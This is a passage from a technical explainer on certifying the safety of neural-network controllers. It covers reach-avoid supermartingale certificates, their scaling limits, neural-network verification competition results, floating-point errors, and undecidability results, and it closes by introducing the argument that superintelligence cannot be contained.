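The ranges are always valid but often too wide, because the method doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. If two units both output *a* and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is 0. The method uses only the range of each output, 0.4 to 0.5, so it returns a range from −0.1 to 0.1. Smaller cells reduce this error.

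The decrease condition also involves the expected value of V after a random disturbance. When there is no randomness, a general-purpose solver can search for a state that violates the conditions. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a line of research that combines such solvers with neural networks trained on samples. But when disturbances are random, the solver would need a formula for the expected value of a neural network over them, and Chatterjee and colleagues write that nobody knows whether one exists in general. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), solvers also scale badly with the number of state variables, and some return false counterexamples, which can add rounds of training.

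Žikelić and colleagues instead divide the possible disturbances into intervals. They bound V from above on each interval, multiply each bound by the interval's probability and add up the results. Suppose the disturbance ω lies between −1 and 1, with a density that falls evenly from its peak at 0 to zero at both ends. Suppose also that V at the next state is 1.2 + 0.4ω. Its true expected value is 1.2. Splitting the disturbances into four equal intervals gives:

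| Range of ω | Probability | Highest V | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 0.450 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.4 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.125 | 1.6 | 0.200 |

The products add up to 1.3, which is 0.1 too high. With twelve intervals the bound is about 1.23. If V is 1.35 now and has to fall by more than 0.1, the state fails the check with four intervals and passes with twelve. The experiments used twelve intervals for each of two disturbances, or 144 combinations, so a grid of 490,000 points could need about 70 million bounds.

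### Three small tasks

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems with two state variables each. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a limit of three hours.

The pendulum task resembles the rod example. The pendulum starts within about 17 degrees of vertical and has to come within about 11 degrees while turning slowly. It must not tilt past about 34 degrees while falling outwards. In the collision task, an agent starts near the left or right edge of a square and has to reach the middle without hitting the obstacles above and below it. The third task is an abstract linear system whose controller can apply only a limited force.

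The team trained each controller with 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. They then ran the loop with several thresholds and reported the highest one it certified. For comparison, they derived bounds from the ranking supermartingales of Lechner and colleagues.

A second experiment tested whether the loop could repair a poor controller. The team cut the first stage to 20 rounds and ran the loop twice, once with the controller fixed and once with both networks adjustable.

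| Task | Ranking supermartingale | RASM | Repair: only V adjustable | Repair: both adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 83.4% | 93.3% | Failed | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | Failed | Failed |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% | Failed | 80.9% |

RASMs gave better bounds on all three tasks. Some differences between the figures may come from the quality of the certificate the program happened to find. For example, the 2D system was certified at 96.7% after the short first stage but only at 93.3% after the long one.

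The 2D task is also very easy. The system starts within 0.05 of the target and more than 1.1 from the nearest unsafe state, and a single disturbance moves each coordinate by at most 0.01. The true success probability is probably far above 93.3%, and Badings and colleagues later certified 99.9999% on the same task. They also tried a harder layout with unsafe regions between the start and the target. Their own implementation of the original method failed on this layout at every threshold they tried, down to 80%, though with a time limit of half an hour instead of three hours.

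On the pendulum, that implementation certified 80% in about twelve minutes on average but didn't reliably certify 90% within half an hour. This supports the claim that the method works, but certifying 92.1% may take much longer or require luck.

In the repair experiment, the loop with a fixed controller failed after seven to ten rounds on each task. When it could adjust both networks, it succeeded after four rounds on the 2D system and three on collision avoidance. It still failed on the pendulum, which shows that the loop needs a decent controller to start from. Žikelić and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with a tailored reward isn't enough and that the controller needs correction. This is reasonable, but adjusting a controller can make it smoother as well as safer, which lowers L<sub>π</sub> and makes the same behaviour easier to certify. The experiment doesn't separate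 the two effects.

Once V has passed the check, the program can sometimes improve the bound without further training. Suppose V is never below 0.2, is at most 1 on the starting set and is at least 10 on the unsafe set. This certifies a bound of 90%. If the program subtracts 0.2 from V everywhere and divides the result by 0.8, the new function is still at most 1 on the starting set but is at least 12.25 on the unsafe set, which certifies about 91.8%. This step is valid as long as the program has checked the decrease condition everywhere that the original V is at most 10.

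### What the guarantee relies on

As with any certificate, nobody has to trust the search, here the training of the two networks, but the check has to be right, including its Lipschitz constants. The program computes bounds for the two networks, but the user supplies L<sub>f</sub>. If an engineer in the earlier example enters 1.2 when the true value is 2.4, the true K is 65 instead of 35, and V has to fall by about 0.19 at each grid point instead of 0.1. The check would pass grid points where V falls by 0.11, even though V could rise at states between them.

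The code also has to follow the mathematics exactly. Interval bounds are rigorous only if the computer rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down, but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to the nearest number it can represent. Published formulas can also contain mistakes. Žikelić and colleagues correctly multiply the bound for each set of disturbances by the set's probability in their main text, but the formula in their appendix multiplies it by the set's volume. If a disturbance is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the volumes add up to 0.2 instead of 1. A program using the appendix formula would then put the expected value of V at about a fifth of its true size, and could certify a system in which V rises. For the disturbances in the paper's experiments, the formula would only make the bound too cautious.

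The program also assumes that the equations of motion and the disturbance distribution are correct, and refining the grid cannot reveal an error in them.

Repeating the check with independent code takes more work than multiplying two factors, because the code has to check the whole grid again. In tests by Badings and colleagues, one round of checking typically took about 20 seconds.

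## How large are the systems that have been certified?

By early 2026, researchers had produced neural certificates that hold over a whole state space for reach-avoid systems with up to five state variables, compared with two in the first experiments by Žikelić and colleagues. Certified probabilities improved much faster, rising on the pendulum from 92.1% to 99.9999%, which cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of almost 80,000.

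### Taking logarithms

An ordinary RASM has to be steep when the threshold *p* is high. For a threshold of 0.999999, V has to rise from at most 1 on the starting set to at least a million on the unsafe set. Badings and colleagues instead train a network to represent W, the natural logarithm of V. W has to be at most 0 on the starting set and at least log(1/(1 − *p*)) on the unsafe set, which is 13.8 for the same threshold. Each additional nine in the threshold raises this lower bound by 2.3.

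The decrease condition becomes

log E[e<sup>W(next state)</sup>] ≤ W(x) − ε,

which means that the expected value of V falls by at least a fixed percentage at each step. It isn't enough for W itself to fall on average. Suppose W is 3 and moves to 1 or 4 with equal probability. Its average drops to 2.5, but V goes from about 20 to an average of about 29, so V isn't a supermartingale.

The main gain is in the check between grid points. The ordinary check allows for V to differ by the same amount, τK, around every grid point. Near the starting set, where V is about 1, that allowance can be far larger than V. In the logarithmic check, W differs by at most τK, so V differs by at most a *factor* of e<sup>τK</sup>. The allowance is then proportional to V, so it is large near the unsafe set and small near the start. In an example from Badings and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.9999 and a state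 where V is about 148, the logarithmic check can use a mesh more than 60 times as coarse along every axis.

The next table uses the square from the previous section, with the starting and unsafe sets a distance 1 apart. For the logarithmic certificate, it assumes that W must fall by 0.1 per step, so the expected value of V falls by nearly a tenth.

| Threshold | Smallest slope of V | Smallest slope of log V | Grid points for V | Grid points for log V |
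|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.6 | 310,000 | 51,000 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 | 190 million | 420,000 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 6.9 | 20 billion | 940,000 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 13.8 | 20 quadrillion | 3.7 million |

Trained networks are steeper than these minimums. The networks that Badings and colleagues plot have output values from −20 to 75, although a range from 0 to 13.8 would be enough.

The controllers and certificates each had three hidden layers of 128 units, or about 33,000 weights. Each setting was run ten times on one graphics card and counted as a success if at least eight runs finished within half an hour. All four tasks with two state variables were certified at 99.9999%, in under three minutes on average. Most of this result comes from using logarithms. On the pendulum, using logarithms alone was enough to reach 99.9999%, while using the tighter Lipschitz bounds alone reached at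 most 90%.

Tasks with more state variables are harder to certify. One task with three variables reached 99.9999% in under eight minutes, but a planar robot, also with three variables, reached only 99.99%. A task with four variables reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. The method usually still worked when the team started from controllers trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms, but no single setting of the training constants suited every task.

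### What discrete steps miss

All these proofs treat time as a series of discrete steps, so a trajectory can count as safe even if it enters a forbidden region between steps. For example, a robot that moves at two metres per second, with ten steps per second, travels 20 centimetres between steps, so it can cross a narrow forbidden strip without being inside it at any step.

Discrete time steps can also distort the motion. Suppose a state shrinks continuously at a rate of half its current value per second. A simple discrete model subtracts half the current value once a second. After four seconds, the real state is at 14% of its starting value and the modeled state is at 6%, so the model makes the system appear to settle faster than it does.

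Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, gave the first neural supermartingale certificates with guarantees in continuous time. Instead of comparing V now with its expected value one step later, they use the rate at which its expected value changes. If a single state variable drifts at rate *f* and noise of strength *g* shakes it all the time, that rate is

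*f*V′ + ½*g*²V″.

The second term comes from the noise and depends on how sharply V curves. For example, with V = x², a drift of −x and noise of strength 1, the rate is −2x² + 1. V therefore rises on average whenever x is within about 0.7 of zero, although without noise it would fall everywhere except at zero. A certificate for the noiseless system would not account for this rise.

The rest works much as it does for a RASM, except that the rate must stay below a fixed negative number outside the target. The program represents the network's first and second derivatives as another network, computes the range of that network's outputs on each cell, and splits the cells that fail the check.

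Neustroev and colleagues tested this on two systems with two variables each. One was a pendulum that had to swing up from near the bottom. Its controller had two hidden layers of 64 units, and its certificate had 32 units per layer. They required a 0.9 probability of reaching the target safely and a 0.9 probability of then staying there forever. Each check took about 15 seconds on a laptop, and a run needed about three checks.

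The guarantee about staying can't be right for the pendulum. The theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the resting point, but the pendulum gets random pushes of constant strength everywhere, so it will eventually leave any bounded region, like the robot with unlimited wheel slips. The guarantee of safe arrival doesn't depend on this assumption. The other test system doesn't have the problem because its noise shrinks with the state.

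Continuous time is also an idealisation. The proof assumes that the controller reacts at every instant, but the rod's controller reads the state fifty times a second and holds its torque constant between readings.

### Five variables, or ten with a gap

*Training with Hard Constraints* improves on this continuous-time method by building the check into training. The program divides the state space into cells, computes an upper bound on how badly V could violate each condition anywhere in each cell, and trains to minimize the sum of these bounds. Once the sum reaches zero, V is a valid certificate and no separate check is needed. During training, the program splits the worst cells and merges neighbouring cells that pass easily.

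The paper measures how the amount of computation grows with the number of variables. It uses geometric Brownian motion, a random process in which the noise is proportional to the state, because variables can be added without changing anything else. The threshold was 0.95 throughout.

| State variables | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
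| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The method of Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory at three variables. Going from four to five variables multiplied the computation time by 27, and if going to six multiplied it by 27 again, the computation would take about five weeks.

The program can also train the controller along with the certificate. Its most realistic example is NASA's XV-15, an aircraft with rotors that tilt forward for level flight. The controller had to take a simulated version from near hover to forward flight. The model had only three state variables, for motion in the vertical plane. The run took almost 23 hours to certify 95%.

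For systems with more variables, the paper requires the conditions to hold at a million random states instead of covering every state. It also adjusts only the last layer of V, so the search becomes a linear program. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables. With ten variables, this method took about a minute and a half and gave a success probability above 99.99%.

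The 99.99% figure holds only if the certificate is valid on the whole state space. The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>, that the certificate is valid on all but at most 0.013% of that space. In ten dimensions, a cube with that share of the volume is 41% as wide as the whole space. The theorem does not rule out a region of that size, lying across the route to the target, where the certificate fails. On this evidence, I would not call the ten-variable system certified in the same sense as the five-variable one.

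The main results side by side:

| Work | System | State variables | Certified probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | Up to 3 hours |
| Badings and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 2 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues | Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 7 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues | Four-variable task | 4 | 99.99% | Up to 90 minutes, half of runs |
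| Neustroev and colleagues | Pendulum, continuous time | 2 | 90% | About 48 seconds of checking |
| *Training with Hard Constraints* | XV-15 aircraft model | 3 | 95% | 23 hours |
| *Training with Hard Constraints* | Brownian motion | 5 | 95% | 32 hours |

### Where the cost comes from

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Uneven cells help a lot, as the five-variable result shows, but they don't remove that growth.

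Deeper networks take more computation to certify because the ranges widen from layer to layer. Suppose each layer only rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees. The true set of outputs stays the same size, but interval bounds enclose it in a new upright box at each layer, and the box gets wider by a factor of about 1.4 each time. After twenty layers it is about a thousand times too wide, so the program has to start from much smaller cells to get a usable answer.

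### Other ways to get a guarantee

Certificates are not the only method, and the main rivals run into similar limits.

**Finite abstraction** divides the state space into cells and bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other. This produces a finite Markov decision process, which is a table of states, actions and transition probabilities. A computer can then work backwards from the target, as in the example of the robot one step from the bench. This avoids the search for a function and can also choose the controller. But the table needs a row for every cell, so it grows exponentially too. Mazouz and colleagues also cite work that builds such abstractions from data, and work that approximates the whole problem with a linear program.

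Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves a partial differential equation for the best result the controller can achieve from each state against the worst disturbance. The solution identifies every state from which safety is possible, whereas a certificate usually covers only some of them. The classical solver stores a value at every point on a grid. A grid with six variables and 100 points per axis has a trillion values, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. Researchers now train neural networks to approximate the solution and then verify the networks.

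**Reachable-set methods** begin with the starting set and enclose every state the system could be in after one step, then two, and so on. They don't have to cover parts of the state space that the system never visits, so they can handle more variables. But the enclosures tend to loosen with each step, and the proof covers only the steps computed. Disturbances must also be bounded.

Checking random samples scales best but gives the weakest guarantee. The ten-variable result used this method. Sampling whole runs instead amounts to ordinary testing, which requires more runs as the threshold rises.

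### Where neural network verifiers stand

A verifier for neural networks takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the outputs, and tries to prove the property or find an input that breaks it. Eleven teams submitted tools to the latest yearly competition by mid-July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

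α,β-CROWN bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs, so it keeps track of dependencies that plain intervals lose. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a unit is switched on or off, and bounds each case again.

The overall score of 94% covers very different problems:

| Problem set | Network parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by the best tool |
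|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image classification, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but the properties for that network concern small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. Its size therefore doesn't show that anyone can prove a controller that large safe. A safety certificate has to hold at every state in the space, and the networks in the safety certificate row of the table are about a thousand times smaller than the image classifiers below. Those smaller networks contain the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate, and the property is that the system stays safe, with no probabilities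 involved.

Image classifiers remain hard to certify, even for small changes to a single photograph. One new problem set uses networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 14% of the images for the hardest of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the competition, it settled 38 of the 60 problems from this set.

Two developers wrote Vibecheck, the tool in second place, in two months with an AI coding assistant that mostly ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 problems, and Ladner and colleagues record no incorrect result for it. This is encouraging for the use of AI systems in the laborious part of verification, but it again raises the question of trust. Tools have to provide their counterexamples, which the organisers can check by running the network. Tools don't have to provide a proof when they report that a property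 holds, so everyone has to rely on their code, which in Vibecheck's case an AI system largely wrote. The organisers want to require checkable proofs in the long run.

Among the other tools, NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 incorrect results and nnenum had 58, though these counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Some problem sets now have known answers, or hidden counterexamples that the usual searches don't find, so that organisers can catch false proofs.

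### Proofs about real numbers, networks in rounded ones

Most verification algorithms model networks in exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. A network that adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts it again returns the input unchanged in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it turns an input of 1 into 0. A proof that the output is at least 0.5 for an input of 1 would therefore be valid in exact arithmetic but wrong about the deployed network.

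Real networks rarely contain such numbers, but smaller errors can still make a verifier wrong when a network is close to the boundary between satisfying and violating a property. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that a trained image classifier gets wrong, although a verifier had declared the classifier robust around the original images. They also constructed networks whose weights make another kind of verifier give a wrong answer.

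The competition has faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that results in borderline cases may still depend on the software or hardware that runs the network, since even the order of additions affects the rounding.

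A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding all bounds outward. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for these errors when it runs on a CPU. An engineer can also prove the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. For a sum of 128 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about eight millionths of the sum of the terms' absolute values. A small controller therefore needs only a modest margin, but the engineer has to track the error through all the layers, and the deployed code has to perform the same calculation that the analysis assumed.

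### How far is this from aircraft, cars and power grids?

A small drone has twelve state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. A grid with only ten cells per axis would have a trillion cells. A simple model of a power grid needs at least two variables per generator, so fifty generators give a hundred. Splitting each axis in two would produce about 10<sup>30</sup> cells. Faster computers won't make it practical to check that many. Proofs would have to exploit the system's structure, for example by treating generators separately and bounding how they affect each other.

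Several competition problems come from industry, but they involve narrower questions. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers about two aircraft and recommend a turn. The verified properties specify which recommendations the network gives for certain ranges of those numbers. They don't guarantee that two aircraft following the advice will miss each other, which would require a model of both aircraft and their pilots. Collins Aerospace supplied the wear networks, which predict how long a part will last, to help such software through aviation approval, but they are not controllers. In another set of problems, networks propose settings for a power grid, and the task is to check whether those settings keep voltages and line loads within limits when demand changes. The designers note that the changes in demand they use don't exactly match physical laws.

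An aircraft-taxiing problem comes closer to verifying a learned controller that uses a camera. Since nobody can list all possible camera images, the designers replaced the camera with a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent everything else in the scene. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof doesn't cover anything the two numbers can't represent, such as an unfamiliar obstacle.

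All the systems above with certified reach-avoid probabilities ran in simulation. The 2024 F-16 flights used a barrier filter on a real aircraft, but the filter supervised a human pilot, and the flights did not require certifying a neural network. For machines with more than a few state variables, using a filter that engineers can analyse seems a quicker way to get a controller onto hardware than proving properties of the whole network, provided that the filter's model of the machine is accurate.

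## Does every safe system have a certificate that can be found?

Faster computers would make larger proofs possible, but they can't remove every limit. A program may return "unknown" for a safe controller for three reasons. There may be no certificate of the required kind. There may be one that the program can't represent, for example because it searches only polynomials of degree four. Or the program may be able to represent the certificate but fail to find it.

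A sound method never certifies a false statement about the model, while a complete method can certify every true statement of the kind it treats. The public needs soundness, which is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that returns "unknown" for everything is sound. Engineers need completeness if they want their safe controllers approved.

### A walk that always arrives but takes forever on average

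A variant of the earlier counter goes up or down by one with equal probability. It stops at 0, no number is unsafe, and it has no upper limit.

Let *q* be the probability that the walk ever reaches 0 from 1. Half the time it gets there in one step. Otherwise it goes to 2, and must then get back to 1 and from there to 0, which has probability *q*². So *q* = 1/2 + *q*²/2, whose only solution is *q* = 1.

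Let *T* be the average number of steps from 1 to 0. The first step counts as one. With probability ½ it takes the counter up to 2, which must then descend from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 0, each taking *T* steps on average. So *T* = 1 + ½ × 2*T* = 1 + *T*. No finite number satisfies this, so the average is infinite. Most runs are short, but a few climb so high that they dominate the average.

To certify that the system reaches 0 with probability 1, a RASM would have to fall by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average at every step until the system gets there. The average number of steps would then be finite, at most V(x<sub>0</sub>)/ε. But the actual average is infinite, so no such RASM exists, even though the system reaches 0 with probability 1.

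The gap only affects a threshold of exactly 1. For a lower threshold, the engineer can pick a cut-off *N* and count a climb to *N* as a failure. She can then use x plus a tiny multiple of x(*N* − x), suitably rescaled, as the certificate. On average, x stays level and x(*N* − x) falls by 1 per step. Starting from 3, this certifies any threshold below 1 − 3/*N*.

| Cut-off *N* | Probability of reaching 0 before *N* | Average steps until 0 or *N* |
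|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 | 81 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 891 |
| 3,000 | 0.999 | 8,991 |
| None | 1 | Infinite |

Kura and Unno (2025) proved a general version of this link between certificates and average times in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*. They consider properties of the form "the system visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often". The expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite from every state exactly when there is a certificate that falls by a fixed amount on each of those visits.

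Kura and Unno also give an example without randomness, a program that keeps returning to the start of its outer loop but has no Streett supermartingale, an older kind of certificate. The program sets *m* to *n*, counts *m* down to zero, adds one to *n* and starts again, forever. A Streett supermartingale has to fall by a fixed amount at each step of the countdown and may rise by at most a fixed amount at each restart. Each countdown is longer than the last, so no fixed limit on the rise is high enough. Kura and Unno remove that limit, and then *m* + 1 works during the countdown.

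### Getting as close as you like

Abate and colleagues showed in their 2025 paper on quantitative certificates that the cut-off trick works very generally. The trick relies on a stochastic invariant, a region of states with a bound on the probability of ever leaving it. The bound comes from a stochastic barrier function that treats every state outside the region as unsafe.

Their theorem assumes that the rules for moving between states don't change over time and, as before, that the property doesn't depend on the first few steps of a run. Then for every ε above zero, there is a region such that runs that stay in it satisfy the property with probability 1, and the probability of staying in it is at least the true probability of satisfying the property minus ε. If the system has finitely many states, some region gives the true probability exactly.

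The proof uses the probability of success from the current state, which changes as the run goes on. With probability 1, this number tends to 1 in runs that succeed and to 0 in runs that fail. The region consists of all states where the number is above a small threshold. If a run stays in the region, the number can't tend to 0, so the run succeeds. Some successful runs leave the region, but fewer do if the threshold is lower.

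In one example, a random walk starts at 10 and at each step goes up with probability 0.51 or down with probability 0.49. It reaches 0 with probability 0.6703. The region of numbers below 50 gives a lower bound of 0.62 on this probability, the one below 100 gives 0.66, and the one below 200 gives 0.6702.

The engineer still has to certify that runs inside the region satisfy the property with probability 1. If their average time is infinite, she faces the original gap again.

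### Certificates that don't have to fall

*Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) closed that gap for programs that end with probability 1. Its rule uses two functions of the program's state, V and U. V must not rise on average. U is a whole number that measures the distance to the end. For any given level, U must have an upper limit across the states where V is below that level, and at each step from those states it must fall with at least some fixed probability above zero.

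For the fair walk, both functions can be x. With probability 1, the walk doesn't stay between 1 and 999 forever, because at every step there is the same 1 in 2<sup>999</sup> chance that the next 999 steps all go down, which would take it to 0. The walk therefore either reaches 0 or climbs to 1,000, and by Ville's inequality, a walk starting from 3 climbs to 1,000 with probability at most 3/1,000. The same argument works for any higher level, and the bound shrinks toward zero as the level rises, so the probability of never reaching 0 is zero.

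Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana proved that every program that ends with probability 1 has such a pair of functions, settling a question open for 40 years. The theorem also covers programs in which an adversary makes some of the choices. It assumes finitely many options at each step and doesn't cover sampling from continuous distributions.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to all omega-regular properties. Its running example is a casino that gives a gambler $1 and lets her bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin. When she runs out, the casino lends to her without limit, but the coin is slightly biased against her while she is in debt. With probability 1, she eventually falls into debt and stays there forever. Earlier certificates that assign a single number to each state can't prove this, because from any positive wealth the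 average time until she falls into debt is infinite.

The method proves the claim in two parts. The rule for the fair walk proves that she falls into debt with probability 1. A second function proves that, once in debt, her chance of ever getting out is below some fixed number less than 1. If she wins 49% of bets while in debt, that chance is at most 49/51, or about 0.96. She may get out of debt a few times, but the probability that she does so infinitely often is zero.

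They proved that every omega-regular property splits this way for any system whose rules don't change over time, even one with continuous states. Their certificates are complete for statements with probability 1, and otherwise come within any ε of the true probability. This completeness holds only if the states can be listed one after another like the whole numbers, and the rod's angle and speed can't be. Covering the rod would require a complete certificate for reaching a target with probability 1 in continuous spaces, a problem Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues leave open.

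### Existing is not the same as being usable

Kura and Unno also describe a certificate that exists whenever an omega-regular property holds with probability 1, with no condition on average times or the kind of state space. It assigns each state a probability distribution over how many relevant steps remain, rather than a single number. They know of no algorithm that constructs one, so they built their tool around a less powerful certificate that a computer can search for.

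Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana showed that one can always write their functions as formulas of arithmetic. But the proof is complete only relative to a method for proving all true statements of arithmetic, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no algorithm can do this.

Practical programs search a much smaller class. On the 0.51 walk, Abate and colleagues' 2025 program proved a lower bound of only 0.380 with polynomials of degree two. With degree five it proved 0.621, but the computation took 88 seconds instead of 9. If the states form a closed and bounded set and the other part of the certificate exists, polynomials of high enough degree can make the probability bound as tight as the engineer wants, but she doesn't know in advance what degree she needs.

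### Can a learned value function be the proof?

Reinforcement learning algorithms often already estimate a value function, which gives the expected total reward from each state, with later rewards discounted. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) worked out when this function can also serve as a certificate.

Suppose the reward is 1 per step in the target and 0 elsewhere, the discount is 1% per step, and the system never leaves the target after reaching it. The value inside the target is then 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. The value is about 93.2 at seven steps from the target and about 94.1 at six. Subtracting these values from 100 gives 6.8 at seven steps and 5.9 at six. The difference shrinks as the system approaches the target, which a certificate should also do.

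The first theorem requires a region that contains the start and that the system never leaves. From every state in this region, the system must reach the rewarded set with probability 1. The average time to reach it must also have a single upper limit across all states where the certificate has to fall strictly. Without that limit, the fall per step could shrink towards zero, as it would on the fair walk. For some properties, the rewarded set includes all states from which the system will never visit A or B again, and working out which states these are is generally unrealistic. A second reward scheme avoids the need to identify them by rewarding visits to B and penalising visits to A, with no discounting at other states. It requires a limit on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B.

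Both theorems deal with properties that hold with probability 1. For a threshold like 0.95, the engineer would also need a stochastic invariant.

The team tested the idea on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, where a move goes in the intended direction only two thirds of the time. For each of eight specifications, they took one controller that always succeeds and one that doesn't, and computed the value functions exactly. All eight good controllers produced valid certificates, and none of the bad ones did. This confirms the theorems, but the grid is small enough for an ordinary model checker to compute the probabilities directly, and the team used one to check the results.

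The theorems don't cover a learned value function, because it is only approximately right. It can still serve as a certificate if the engineer checks that the conditions hold at every state in the region. The error it can tolerate depends on the distance to the target. If every value is within *e* of the truth, the fall per step can be wrong by up to 2*e*. Seven steps from the target the true fall is 0.94, so errors below 0.47 are harmless. At 500 steps the fall is about 0.0066, and an error of 0.004 on a scale of 100 could invalidate the proof. Under the second scheme, the exact function stays level on average at states outside A and B, so even the slightest error can make it rise there. When a check fails, the engineer doesn't know whether the fault is in the controller or the estimate. Abate and colleagues leave open how to diagnose such failures.

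### Questions no algorithm can settle

Even if every safe system has a certificate, that doesn't give us an algorithm that always finds it. For some very simple kinds of systems, no algorithm can always decide whether a system ever reaches a given state.

An affine map computes each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. According to *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025), an algorithm can decide whether repeating one affine map ever takes a given point to another, in any number of dimensions. A piecewise affine map applies a different affine map in each of several regions with straight edges. For these maps, the question is undecidable even with two coordinates, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. With one coordinate and two intervals, the question was still open in 2025, and *Reachability in Injective Piecewise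 Affine Maps* (2023) calls it one of the most basic open problems in the theory of dynamical systems.

The reason is that two coordinates are enough to simulate a computer. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Suppose the digits from its current position to the right are 3, 1, 4, and those to the left, nearest first, are 2, 7. We can store these as 0.314 and 0.27, the coordinates of a point in the plane. The machine is reading a 3 exactly when the point is in the region where the first number is at least 0.3 and below 0.4. To move one place right, we multiply the first number by 10 and subtract 3, which gives 0.14. We then add 3 to the second number and divide by 10, which gives 0.327. Each region has its own affine formula, and an extra digit records the machine's internal state. The machine halts exactly when the point enters a certain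 region, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

This also applies to neural networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of such units computes a piecewise affine function. A saturated linear system updates its values by linear rules and clips them to between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units are enough to do the clipping. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) notes that even these systems can simulate Turing machines.

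However, the construction needs unlimited time and precision. If there is a deadline, a computer can follow the point until then. If each coordinate has 32 bits, there are only 2<sup>64</sup> possible states, so the system must eventually repeat itself, although that could take too long to wait for. A random disturbance of 0.001 would scramble the tape from the third digit on.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, extends Turing's result to nearly every question about a program's behaviour. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does. Safety is one such behaviour. Suppose we add an unsafe action to the end of any harmless program. The new program is unsafe exactly when the original halts, so a perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem.

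### Decidable but possibly very slow

For a single pass through a ReLU network, by contrast, an algorithm can always decide whether some input breaks a given linear property. Each unit is either on or off, and once we fix which units are on, the network becomes an affine map and the question is easy to answer. But a controller with two layers of 128 units has up to 2<sup>256</sup> (about 10<sup>77</sup>) on-off patterns.

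Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this question is NP-complete. A bad input is easy to check once found, so the question is in NP. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, because networks can compute logical formulas. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1. Other units can compute "and" and "not", and penalise inputs between 0 and 1. A fast exact verifier could therefore determine whether any given logical formula has a solution, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case.

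This statement is about the worst case. The winner of the 2026 verification competition settled 94% of the problems, some of which involved millions of parameters.

### Do these results rule out guaranteed safe AI?

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sets out and answers an argument by Alfonseca and colleagues. They argue that a superintelligent machine would be general enough to run any program, so guaranteeing its safety would mean guaranteeing the safety of every program, which Rice's theorem rules out.

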